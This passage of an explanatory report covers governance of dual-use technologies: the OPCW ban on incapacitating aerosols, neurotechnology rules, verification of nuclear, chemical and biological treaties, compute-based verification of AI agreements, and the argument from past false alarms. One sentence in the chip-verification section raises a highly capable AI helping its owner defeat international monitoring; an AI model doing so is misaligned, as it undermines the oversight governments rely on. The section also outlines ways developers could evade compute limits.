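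Better planning would have saved lives, but the gas would still have been unsafe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a typical person passes out after inhaling one unit and dies after ten. One of the bombers needs two units and sits where the gas is only a third as dense as the average. To be sure of stopping that bomber, the people releasing the gas need an average dose of six units, and a hostage beside a vent who breathes in twice the average gets a fatal 12. In 2003 Lynn Klotz, Martin Furmanski and Mark Wheelis modelled this problem and estimated that about 10% of those exposed would die even if the drug's lethal dose were 1,000 times its incapacitating dose, a wider margin than any known anaesthetic has. The Royal Society concluded that an absolutely safe incapacitating agent is not technically feasible, because targets differ in size, age and health and need medical care afterwards.

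### Narrowing the exception

On December 1, 2021, the treaty's members decided that using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, and China and Russia voted against, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*. The decision relies on findings by the OPCW's scientific advisers that such aerosols can have "a very low safety margin" and that the chemicals do not meet the definition of riot control agents.

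The decision has several limits. It covers aerosols but not darts or injections. It interprets the treaty rather than amending it, because a single vote against can defeat an amendment. It also rests explicitly on the current state of science, so a government that developed a safer gas could ask members to reconsider. The decision goes beyond use in one respect. It notes that a munition specifically designed to harm people with these aerosols is a chemical weapon, so the rule applies to a physical object as well as an intention.

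Opponents criticized the decision as vague and challenged its legality. In March 2021, the *Statement by the Delegation of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) objected to "major technical ambiguities and legal uncertainties" in the draft. After the vote, the Russian state news agency TASS reported that Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, had objected that the decision does not specify which chemicals it bans, although about 10,000 such substances have uses in farming, medicine and elsewhere. This objection misreads the decision, which bans one use of the chemicals rather than the chemicals themselves. Listing them would bring back the problem that the general purpose criterion was written to solve.

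Russia also argued that the OPCW can decide only by consensus, so the decision "will not have any legal or practical meaning". Under the treaty, members should seek consensus, but two-thirds of those voting can decide a matter of substance if consensus isn't reached. The decision received 85 of 95 votes, or 89%. Russia's legal argument is weak, but its refusal to accept the rule matters in practice because Russia was responsible for the Moscow gas.

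The US State Department had long worried that some countries were using the exemption to hide work on offensive weapons. In the agency report carried by LatestLY, it said the vote had effectively ended the exemption. That overstates the change, since police may still use tear gas and the decision covers only one way of delivering one class of chemicals. There is also little evidence yet that the decision has affected conduct. Moscow was still the only known large-scale use when members voted 19 years later, so a few more years without another would not show that the rule works.

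### Recommendations and one binding law

The chemical weapons treaty does not cover implants or headbands that record brain activity. Governments have mostly relied on softer instruments for these devices. Besides the Royal Society's report, the main ones come from the Human Brain Project, a large research programme the European Union funded from 2013 to 2023; the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries; UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture; and Chile.

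| Instrument | Main demands | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Society report, 2012 | Teach neuroscientists about dual use, settle the legal status of incapacitating chemicals, review military and police research ethically | Advice |
| Human Brain Project opinion, 2018 | Consider political, security, intelligence and military uses of research, and train researchers to recognise them | Advice |
| OECD recommendation, 2019 | Nine principles, including safety assessment, protection of brain data and monitoring for misuse | Not binding |
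| Chile's constitutional amendment, 2021 | Legislation must protect brain activity and the information drawn from it | Binding |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2025 | No coercion or social control, voluntary use at work, limits on use in children | Not binding |

Chile's amendment has had the clearest effect on anyone's conduct. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted it, bought an Emotiv headset, which records the brain's electrical activity, and sued the American company for keeping the recordings. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. The ruling concerned a single consumer product and falls far short of preventing political control.

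The evidence that the Royal Society's report had influence is more circumstantial. In it, the society asked the British government to explain an apparent shift in its reading of the law-enforcement exception, and asked the treaty's members to settle the status of incapacitating chemicals at their 2013 review conference. The society followed up with a seminar at OPCW headquarters that February, which it recorded in *The Chemical Weapons Convention and convergent trends in science and technology* (2013). In April Britain told the conference that it neither held nor was developing such chemicals for law enforcement. The timing suggests that the report had some influence, though Britain may only have been describing its existing practice. The conference left the general question open, and members answered part of it eight years later.

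The Human Brain Project's opinion identified a flaw in the European Union's practice of funding only civilian research, since armies can read the published results too. The project later ran training and a working group on dual use, and the OECD has published a toolkit to help governments apply its principles. These steps show that institutions responded, but not that any laboratory, company or army dropped a harmful use.

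UNESCO's recommendation comes closest to addressing the fear of political control. *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, a summary by the UK National Commission for UNESCO and its Canadian and German counterparts, says governments should ensure that nobody uses neurotechnology for social control, for coercing people into conformity or for unlawful surveillance of their mental states. It also says that workers should have to opt in and be free to opt out at any time, and that healthy children should not use neurotechnology to improve their performance. The recommendation is not legally binding, as the law blog Inside Privacy notes, so it cannot prohibit coercion, although the summary describes it as doing so. Governments likely to use brain data against dissidents have little reason to follow it voluntarily.

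UNESCO's definition has a well-chosen scope. It covers brain recordings and any other data that people can use to infer mental states, such as eye movements and heart rate. A 2024 California privacy law protects neural data but excludes anything inferred from other sources. Pulse data that an employer uses to estimate stress would therefore fall under UNESCO's definition but not California's, though only California's has legal force.

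### When regulating by purpose works

The main strength of a purpose-based rule is that it covers inventions its drafters did not know about. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in secret, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists did not include them until 2020. When attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the convention's general purpose criterion already made it an illegal weapon. Routine inspections, however, concentrate on listed chemicals.

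A rule based on purpose also preserves legitimate uses. A ban on mirror bacteria can target the organism itself because hardly anyone needs one, but a ban on fentanyl would take an important painkiller away from hospitals.

Outsiders cannot inspect intentions, so any purpose a rule permits can be used as a cover story. The law-enforcement exception grew in this way, although its text stayed the same. Governments interpreted it more generously, and some developed weapons that its wording did not clearly forbid. The best remedies so far tie purpose to something observable, such as the amount of a chemical, the design of a munition or the delivery method. These remedies help only if the owner has to disclose such facts, and Russia did not disclose them after the siege.

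### Purpose, capability and name in AI law

AI is more like fentanyl than mirror bacteria in that the same system can have both valuable and harmful uses. The European Union's AI Act therefore regulates many systems by purpose. For example, it bans AI that infers emotions from biometric data at work or school, except for medical or safety purposes. The Act allows systems that detect tired drivers because it does not count fatigue as an emotion. An employer could try to present a system for monitoring morale as a fatigue detector.

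The Act makes purpose easier to check by defining it as the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, which regulators can read. This works less well for general-purpose models, because a provider may truthfully describe one as useful for almost anything. For these models, the Act relies on training compute and other evidence of capability.

The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. It still covers systems sold for both military and civilian use, and military systems that police later adopt for ordinary work. The word "exclusively" keeps the exception fairly narrow on paper, but a supplier can still build a separate, exempt version for an army. The chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, applies above all to armies and permits civilian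 uses, while the AI Act leaves out the users whose mistakes or malice could do the most damage. The Act's drafters had limited freedom because the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states.

Regulating by capability avoids having to judge intentions. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes a voluntary American framework under which the National Security Agency (NSA) tests new models against a secret benchmark to decide which count as frontier models. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to score just below the threshold, but it also keeps them from knowing where the threshold is, though they can ask the agency for a forecast while a model is still in development.

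A name can also affect what people think a law covers. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the order did not change the law's scope, because it gives the new term the existing statutory definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Trump's January 2025 order on AI (Federal Register, 2025) used the same definition.

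That definition is broad enough to include software that recommends films. The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses "superintelligence" to mean something that does not yet exist. Federal usage is also unsettled. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both "artificial intelligence" and "superintelligence" on the websites of the State and Energy departments. California has told its agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve the new term for models at or near actual superintelligence.

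For now the confusion mostly inconveniences people who write contracts and compliance rules, but the order also starts work on a new legal definition. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until November 28, to propose one. If Congress adopted a broad definition, a later ban on "super intelligence" that relied on it would cover software that recommends films. If Congress replaced the existing definition of AI with a narrow one, laws that now apply to ordinary AI systems could stop applying to them.

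## International control of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

A treaty can forbid the right things and still fail if nobody can find out what its members are doing. Russia, for example, never disclosed the exact formula or dose of the gas it used to end the Moscow theatre siege. Verification means checking that parties keep an agreement, through inspections, declarations or monitoring. The three main treaties against weapons of mass destruction differ widely in how much verification they allow. Nuclear inspectors weigh plutonium and chemical inspectors visit factories, but the biological treaty has no inspectors.

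### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations under which countries would surrender nuclear technology to an international authority that would control the world's uranium and have a monopoly on every dangerous nuclear activity. The plan's designers preferred international ownership to inspection of national plants because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so an inspector would have to judge the owner's intentions. If only the authority may enrich uranium, anyone else's enrichment plant is a violation regardless of its purpose.

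Baruch's version also removed the veto over punishing violators and let the United States keep its bombs until the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. A UN commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

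*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes two accounts of why the Baruch Plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe blame Cold War tensions, sovereignty concerns, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and infer that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Neither account depends on inspectors being unable to do their job. In 1946 only one country had the bomb and uranium was scarce, so the technical conditions for control were about as good as they have ever been.

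### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires much less. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons. In return, they promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members agreed never to acquire the bomb and to accept inspections. The treaty also provides for all members to have access to peaceful nuclear technology. Boudreaux and colleagues think this bargain became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both saw an advantage in keeping the bomb from everyone else.

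The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Much of their work resembles an audit. They compare a plant's records with their own measurements and calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant's measured stock of nuclear material falls short of its records by much more than the measurement error, the shortfall suggests that somebody has diverted material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes a year, a measurement error of 1% amounts to 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors also rely on cameras, seals and frequent visits.

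Audits of declared nuclear sites cannot reveal undeclared ones. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected sites until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up a protocol giving inspectors wider access, but each country chooses whether to accept it. Iran began a secret programme in the late 1990s, and an exiled opposition group exposed it in 2002, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies*. IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations.

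The IAEA can only report violations, and governments decide what to do about them. UN Security Council sanctions on Iran led to a 2015 deal that limited its nuclear programme and allowed extensive inspections. The United States withdrew in 2018, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying, and Iran began to break the limits as American sanctions returned. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA.

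Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than people once feared. In March 1963, when four countries had them, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do: the five that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the treaty. Many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American or Soviet protection instead, and others found it too expensive. The treaty also did not bind India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, and it did not stop North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

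### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. It has 187 members but no means of checking whether they comply. Since 1987, members have been supposed to submit annual reports on their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks. A three-person support unit handles the paperwork, according to Wasil and colleagues.

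The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and within about a year set up Biopreparat, a covert weapons programme that came to employ more than 50,000 people. It stockpiled anthrax and smallpox and prepared some agents for use on intercontinental missiles. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected the truth but had no right under the treaty to inspect the site. Western governments learned the programme's scale only from defectors, starting with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989.

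Wasil and colleagues conclude that this violation went undetected because the convention lacked verification and relied on members to report on themselves. That is true, but verification might not have been feasible. Microbes multiply, so a government can destroy its stock before an inspection and later regrow it from a single vial. The tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Inspectors who counted or weighed materials, as the IAEA's do, would therefore learn very little.

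Negotiators worked on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention during the 1990s, and the United States rejected it in 2001. The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, objected that a violator could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The United States also feared that inspectors would expose companies' trade secrets. Addressing the first objection would worsen the second, because inspections thorough enough to catch a violator would also reveal more secrets.

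Visits would still have had some value. In January 1991, British and American experts toured four Soviet sites and came away convinced that scientists there had worked on weapons, despite their hosts' denials. The experts knew where to go and what to look for because Pasechnik, an insider, had told them.

### Declaring and inspecting chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans poisons according to their intended use, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check compliance. Members must declare their weapons and many of their civilian factories. For example, they must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year, because phosgene is used to make plastics but was also a poison gas in the First World War. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, which totalled more than 72,000 tonnes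 and were the largest arsenal any treaty has eliminated under inspection.

If one member suspects another of hiding something, it can demand a challenge inspection at short notice. The accused country cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, within 12 hours, can stop the inspection. In principle this closes the gap that Iraq and Iran exploited, but no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Accusing another government is a serious diplomatic step, and a search that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser.

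Syria's record was worse than Iran's. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it continued to use chemical weapons. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Russia protected it with vetoes in the Security Council. After rebels overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been part of the weapons programme, compared with the 27 that the old government had declared.

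Russia has faced little more than embarrassment for its own conduct. The United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed sanctions. Russia also lost its bid for re-election to the Executive Council.

### Conditions for verification

Four conditions account for much of the difference between these treaties: whether there is a scarce physical input that inspectors can track, whether inspectors can detect facilities, whether members tolerate intrusive inspections, and whether members benefit from joining.

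| Condition | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Plutonium and enriched uranium, which are hard to make | Some ingredients, though many have large civilian markets | None, because microbes multiply |
| Detectable facilities | Mostly large and specialised plants | Large factories, but not small workshops | Hard to tell from vaccine plants |
| Tolerable intrusion | Routine at declared civilian sites | Routine at declared sites, with safeguards for trade secrets | The United States rejected a protocol in 2001 |
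| Benefit for joining | Access to reactor technology | Trade in some listed chemicals, help if attacked | Little beyond the ban itself |

The strength of the inspections closely matches the conditions in the table, but this is a weak test because the conditions come from the same three cases. The conditions also explain only whether governments *can* verify an agreement, and several failures, including those of the Baruch Plan and New START, had other causes.

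New START was the last in a series of treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear missiles. Each side verified the other's compliance by watching missile silos with satellites and sending inspectors to bases. Under an earlier treaty, START I, inspectors had also monitored some facilities around the clock. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the limits, but neither could confirm that the other was doing so. Verification had failed because Russia was no longer willing to be inspected, not because missiles had become harder to count. The treaty expired in February 2026.

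Insiders and opponents uncovered more of the secret programmes than the treaties' designs would suggest. Exiles exposed Iran's nuclear programme, and defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Inspectors were most useful afterwards, when they could turn an accusation into a finding that other governments would accept.

### Learning from the bomb

Wasil and colleagues compared five of these regimes to find lessons for AI: the IAEA, the START treaties, the OPCW, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group whose members coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods. For each, they examined its purpose, its powers, how members make decisions, and at least one case in which a country broke or undermined the rules.

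Wasil and colleagues' main finding is that an AI agreement will need robust verification. They also found that successful bodies reserve seats for the leading powers while guaranteeing some to every region. The IAEA's board, for instance, has 13 members with advanced nuclear technology and 22 elected by the wider membership. Deciding everything by consensus can paralyse an agreement. Russia has blocked updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists, and the other members have no formal way to expel it. For AI, they suggest either a treaty between the United States and China that borrows from START, or a broader one that gives leading AI countries extra weight.

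Case studies like these show how agreements break down better than they show how often agreements work. They cannot include violations that nobody discovered, and they miss countries that decided against cheating because they feared inspectors, since those decisions leave no record.

Hatz's 2025 review covers only the nuclear precedent. It draws on 43 English-language pieces, found through academic databases and web searches, that use nuclear history or theory to make recommendations about AI. They fall into four groups, on early nuclear history, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most of those also stress its limits. Software is harder to track than uranium, AI develops faster than institutions do, private companies lead it, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger.

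Hatz nevertheless defends the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI, arguing that it can be useful even where the technologies differ. It can be a source of concepts. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues adapt nuclear deterrence theory into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals hold back from seeking a decisive lead because each could sabotage the other's data centres. The analogy also provides warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, and widens the range of options that people will consider. Between 1944 and 1951, serious politicians discussed handing nuclear weapons to an international body, so a similar proposal for AI is harder to dismiss as naive.

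Rebecca Gibbons (2026) is more critical, and argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The evidence for this comes more from government than from scholarship. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks analysts have neglected three parts of the analogy: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself.

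Gibbons finds the comparison with nuclear command partly helpful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise make a decision that eventually affects millions of people. Many people are uneasy about one person having so much power in either case. But a launch kills directly, whereas a released model does harm later, through the people who misuse it. Nuclear weapons have also never been released for general use, as AI models are.

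Hatz and Gibbons mostly describe different users of the analogy. The researchers in Hatz's review looked at several decades of nuclear history and found treaties, inspectorates and warnings. The officials Gibbons quotes took one episode from it, a crash programme to build a weapon before Germany, which turned out to be nowhere near a bomb. The analogy widens the options for people who know about the Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as well as Los Alamos, but it narrows them for others. Hatz's review also cannot show that the analogy does more good than harm overall, because it left out articles that discuss the comparison without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory.

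### Inspecting chips and data centres

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium. Few companies can make them, and the largest training runs need very large numbers of them. A developer that wanted to perform 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, in 100 days would need about 29,000 chips if each managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what a leading chip of 2023 achieves in practice. With cooling, they would draw around 40 megawatts, as much as a small city.

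A large data centre is hard to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists ways to find one, including satellite and infrared images, records from companies that supply specialised parts, and visits to suspect buildings. It also suggests checking a building's design for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more doubtful about finding rogue data centres and recommends tracking the chips themselves. The two approaches work best together, because a register of chips would show that some had gone missing and satellite images might show where they went.

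Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that some chips keep running existing AI services while large-scale training stays forbidden. Power use, heat and network traffic give clues about whether chips are training a model or running one. The proposal would also limit traffic between groups of chips, which would slow training severely while barely affecting a chatbot. During training, the groups repeatedly exchange corrections to the whole model, and one full set for a model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes. A group that answers users' questions mainly sends out text.

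Developers could partly get around such a limit. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind trained small language models on separate groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than usual, with about the same results. In some training, a model mostly attempts problems and learns from its successes, and for much of that time the chips behave as they would when serving users. Splitting the work across many small sites makes each site harder to spot, though *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that whistleblowers and records of who holds each chip would still help.

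A deeper problem is that better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with fewer chips. Physics limits how little plutonium a bomb can contain, but nobody knows of a comparable minimum for the computing that AI needs. At the rate of improvement that Epoch AI estimated, the imaginary developer would need only about 3,600 chips in two years, instead of 29,000. They would draw 5 megawatts, less than many ordinary data centres use. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose that experts lower the legal threshold whenever a model reaches a given performance with less computing. One of the co-authors works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. The procedure would keep the rule up to date, but every reduction would bring more and smaller sites under inspection.

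A government would learn very little about copied weights by inspecting chips. The weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and roughly a dozen chips can run the model. An audit can detect stolen plutonium because it is missing from the stock, but a thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place. Developers such as Moonshot also publish weights, which leaves inspectors nothing to guard. Controls on chips could still stop someone from training a more powerful model, but not from using one that has already spread.

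At least for now, the largest AI training runs therefore meet the conditions on inputs and facilities. It is less certain that intrusive inspection would be acceptable, because data centres hold customers' private information as well as their owners' secrets. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to accept more intrusion the more danger they see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the possibility that a highly capable AI might help its owner defeat the monitoring, a difficulty no nuclear inspector has faced.

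The countries that are ahead in AI would have to provide the benefit for joining. One proposal that Hatz describes, "Chips for Peace", would share the gains from AI with countries that regulate it and restrict chip supplies to countries that refuse. The United States currently restricts China's access to chips without offering it membership in any agreement in return. This gives China a reason to build its own supply, which would be harder to track through an international register.

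### What the United States and China agreed

Any serious agreement would need both leading AI powers, the United States and China. Their officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the subject came up again at two summits in autumn 2026. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House announced that both countries had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the report of the agreement by China's state news agency, *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), calls it artificial intelligence.

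Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

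The broader of these commitments would seem to cover defences that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person can react, while the narrower one might not restrict most battlefield uses of AI. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Verifying the pledge would be harder than counting chips. A drone that needs a person's approval to fire can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software change can turn one into the other. For now each side has to take the pledge on trust, as with the Biological Weapons Convention. The incident channel is more modest but easier to judge, since each government will know whether the other used it when something went wrong.

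Neither arrangement limits how powerful an AI system either country may build, and competition over hardware is intensifying. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

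## Whether past false alarms count against warnings about AI

A government that sees little danger in AI has little reason to let inspectors into its data centres. Many opponents of AI regulation think the danger is mostly imaginary. They often argue that people wrongly predicted disaster from earlier technologies, so warnings about AI are probably wrong too. This argument from false alarms uses precedent as evidence of how likely a danger is.

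### The argument and the people who make it

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People have usually overestimated the dangers of new technologies.
2. AI is a new technology.
3. People are therefore probably overestimating the dangers of AI.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) gave the best-known version of the argument from past false alarms in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World", writing that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the Internet, has set off a moral panic. Later in the month the essay came out, he saw similarities between fear of AI and "COVID hysteria" (Fortune, 2023).

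Yann LeCun, who thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is negligible, argued the same way in a public debate in June 2023. He said that Socrates feared writing would ruin people's memories, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people once thought nobody could breathe on a train going 50 kilometres an hour. Yoshua Bengio, on the other side, objected that AI is unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself. LeCun answered that people had said this about computers 50 years earlier.

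Andreessen concedes that many technologies have had bad outcomes. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is blunter and describes fear of AI as the latest in a line of panics that all proved mistaken. One of its examples is a 2019 warning that tens of millions would quickly die in the next pandemic, which it contrasts with seven million deaths from Covid-19. But the seven million counts only deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the warning was much closer to the truth than the comparison suggests.

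The comparison with Covid appears again in the title of a September 2026 essay by the political writer Michael Lind, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*. Lind (2026) argues that existing laws, with some modifications, can deal with any threat from AI. He also says there is no "one" AI, only a tool with separate applications in fields such as medicine and national security. If that is right, it also weakens the argument from false alarms, because the second premise treats AI as a single technology comparable to trains or printing.

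### What the record shows about belief

A stronger version of the argument treats past false alarms as evidence about people instead of technologies. Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about industrial society, makes it in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). Since the First World War, large numbers of people have expected modern weapons, nuclear fallout, overpopulation, pollution and global warming to destroy civilisation. He thinks these fears follow a pattern. Intellectuals describe something that would be fatal if taken to an extreme, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then use looser assumptions to describe how it could happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story without the caveats. After 20 or 30 years people lose interest, usually without anyone refuting the original argument.

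*The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* similarly describes extinction panics as brief spikes that follow rapid changes in science, technology and geopolitics, with the 1920s as an earlier example. If people are this ready to believe in an apocalypse, widespread fear of AI is weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

Alarm about a technology is weaker evidence of danger when harmless technologies often cause alarm too, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that one new technology in 100 is catastrophic, and that 90% of the catastrophic ones cause widespread alarm. If 9% of the harmless ones also cause widespread alarm, then such alarm raises the probability that a technology is catastrophic from 1% to about 9%. If 45% of the harmless ones cause it, the probability rises only to about 2%.

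A history of false alarms can therefore make alarm nearly worthless as evidence, but alarm would be evidence of safety only if harmless technologies frightened people more often than dangerous ones do. Past false alarms also don't weaken reasons for concern that don't depend on how many people are worried, such as an experiment or an argument about how AI systems work. Landau-Taylor accepts this and says people should judge each prediction on its technical merits. He asks only that they insist on an argument with no critical steps missing, a much more modest conclusion than CSIS draws.

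The same caution applies to experts. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes the alarm that followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, in 2026. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, supported Coxon and put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on AI, called this estimate "not unreasonable". Ball complains that hardly anyone asked where such claims came from, because people assumed that whoever builds the technology must know best. The complaint is fair about the numbers, because researchers learn a lot about models by training them, but nobody has a track record of forecasting extinctions. It is less persuasive as an explanation of the warnings, since Coxon left the industry's leading companies to criticise them.

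### Grey goo

Grey goo is one of the most useful cases because the person who first described it later explained what was wrong with it. In the 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed molecule-sized machines that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, a later study by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, reprints Drexler's warning that tough artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". According to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, the book gave the idea only two paragraphs and a footnote, but popular magazines soon spread it.

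The scenario gained a prominent advocate in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species, and proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous research. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight instead.

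Freitas quantified the danger that same year. Machines that digested living matter would give off heat, so the faster they spread, the easier they would be to detect. He calculated that replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. That might give authorities time to respond, although the calculation did not show that they would succeed.

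Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering assessed nanotechnology for the government in July 2004. They found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating nanomachines were possible, and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or companies. They were more concerned about manufactured nanoparticles, which already existed and might be toxic.

Drexler had revised the scenario that June, in a paper with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. They argued that manufacturing systems would be simpler and more efficient if they did not copy themselves, so nobody had a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would need. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, described the alternative as a desktop factory no more mobile than a printer. He still thought runaway replication was physically possible,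 but called grey goo "an obsolete distraction" from the greater danger that people would deliberately misuse nanotechnology.

Forty years later, nobody can make either the replicators or the desktop factories, so the alarm was premature. But it is too simple to call it a false alarm, because nobody has shown that the mechanism is impossible. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that machines could not place atoms in the way Drexler imagined, but Drexler disagreed, and no one has built a machine that would settle the question.

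A change of design did address the alarm in theory, but Drexler says the reason for the change was efficiency, not fear. Researchers began to discard small self-replicating systems more than a decade before 2004, and in a separate comment Drexler cites his 1992 book as evidence that the early ideas were soon obsolete. Joy was therefore warning the public in 2000 about a design that its inventor had already abandoned. This fits Landau-Taylor's claim that a vivid story can persist after the argument behind it is gone, though he counts grey goo among the scares that never caused much public anxiety.

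Drexler says the false alarm hampered public debate and led scientists to deny sound ideas. He doesn't regret describing the risk, but wishes he had given it a less catchy name.

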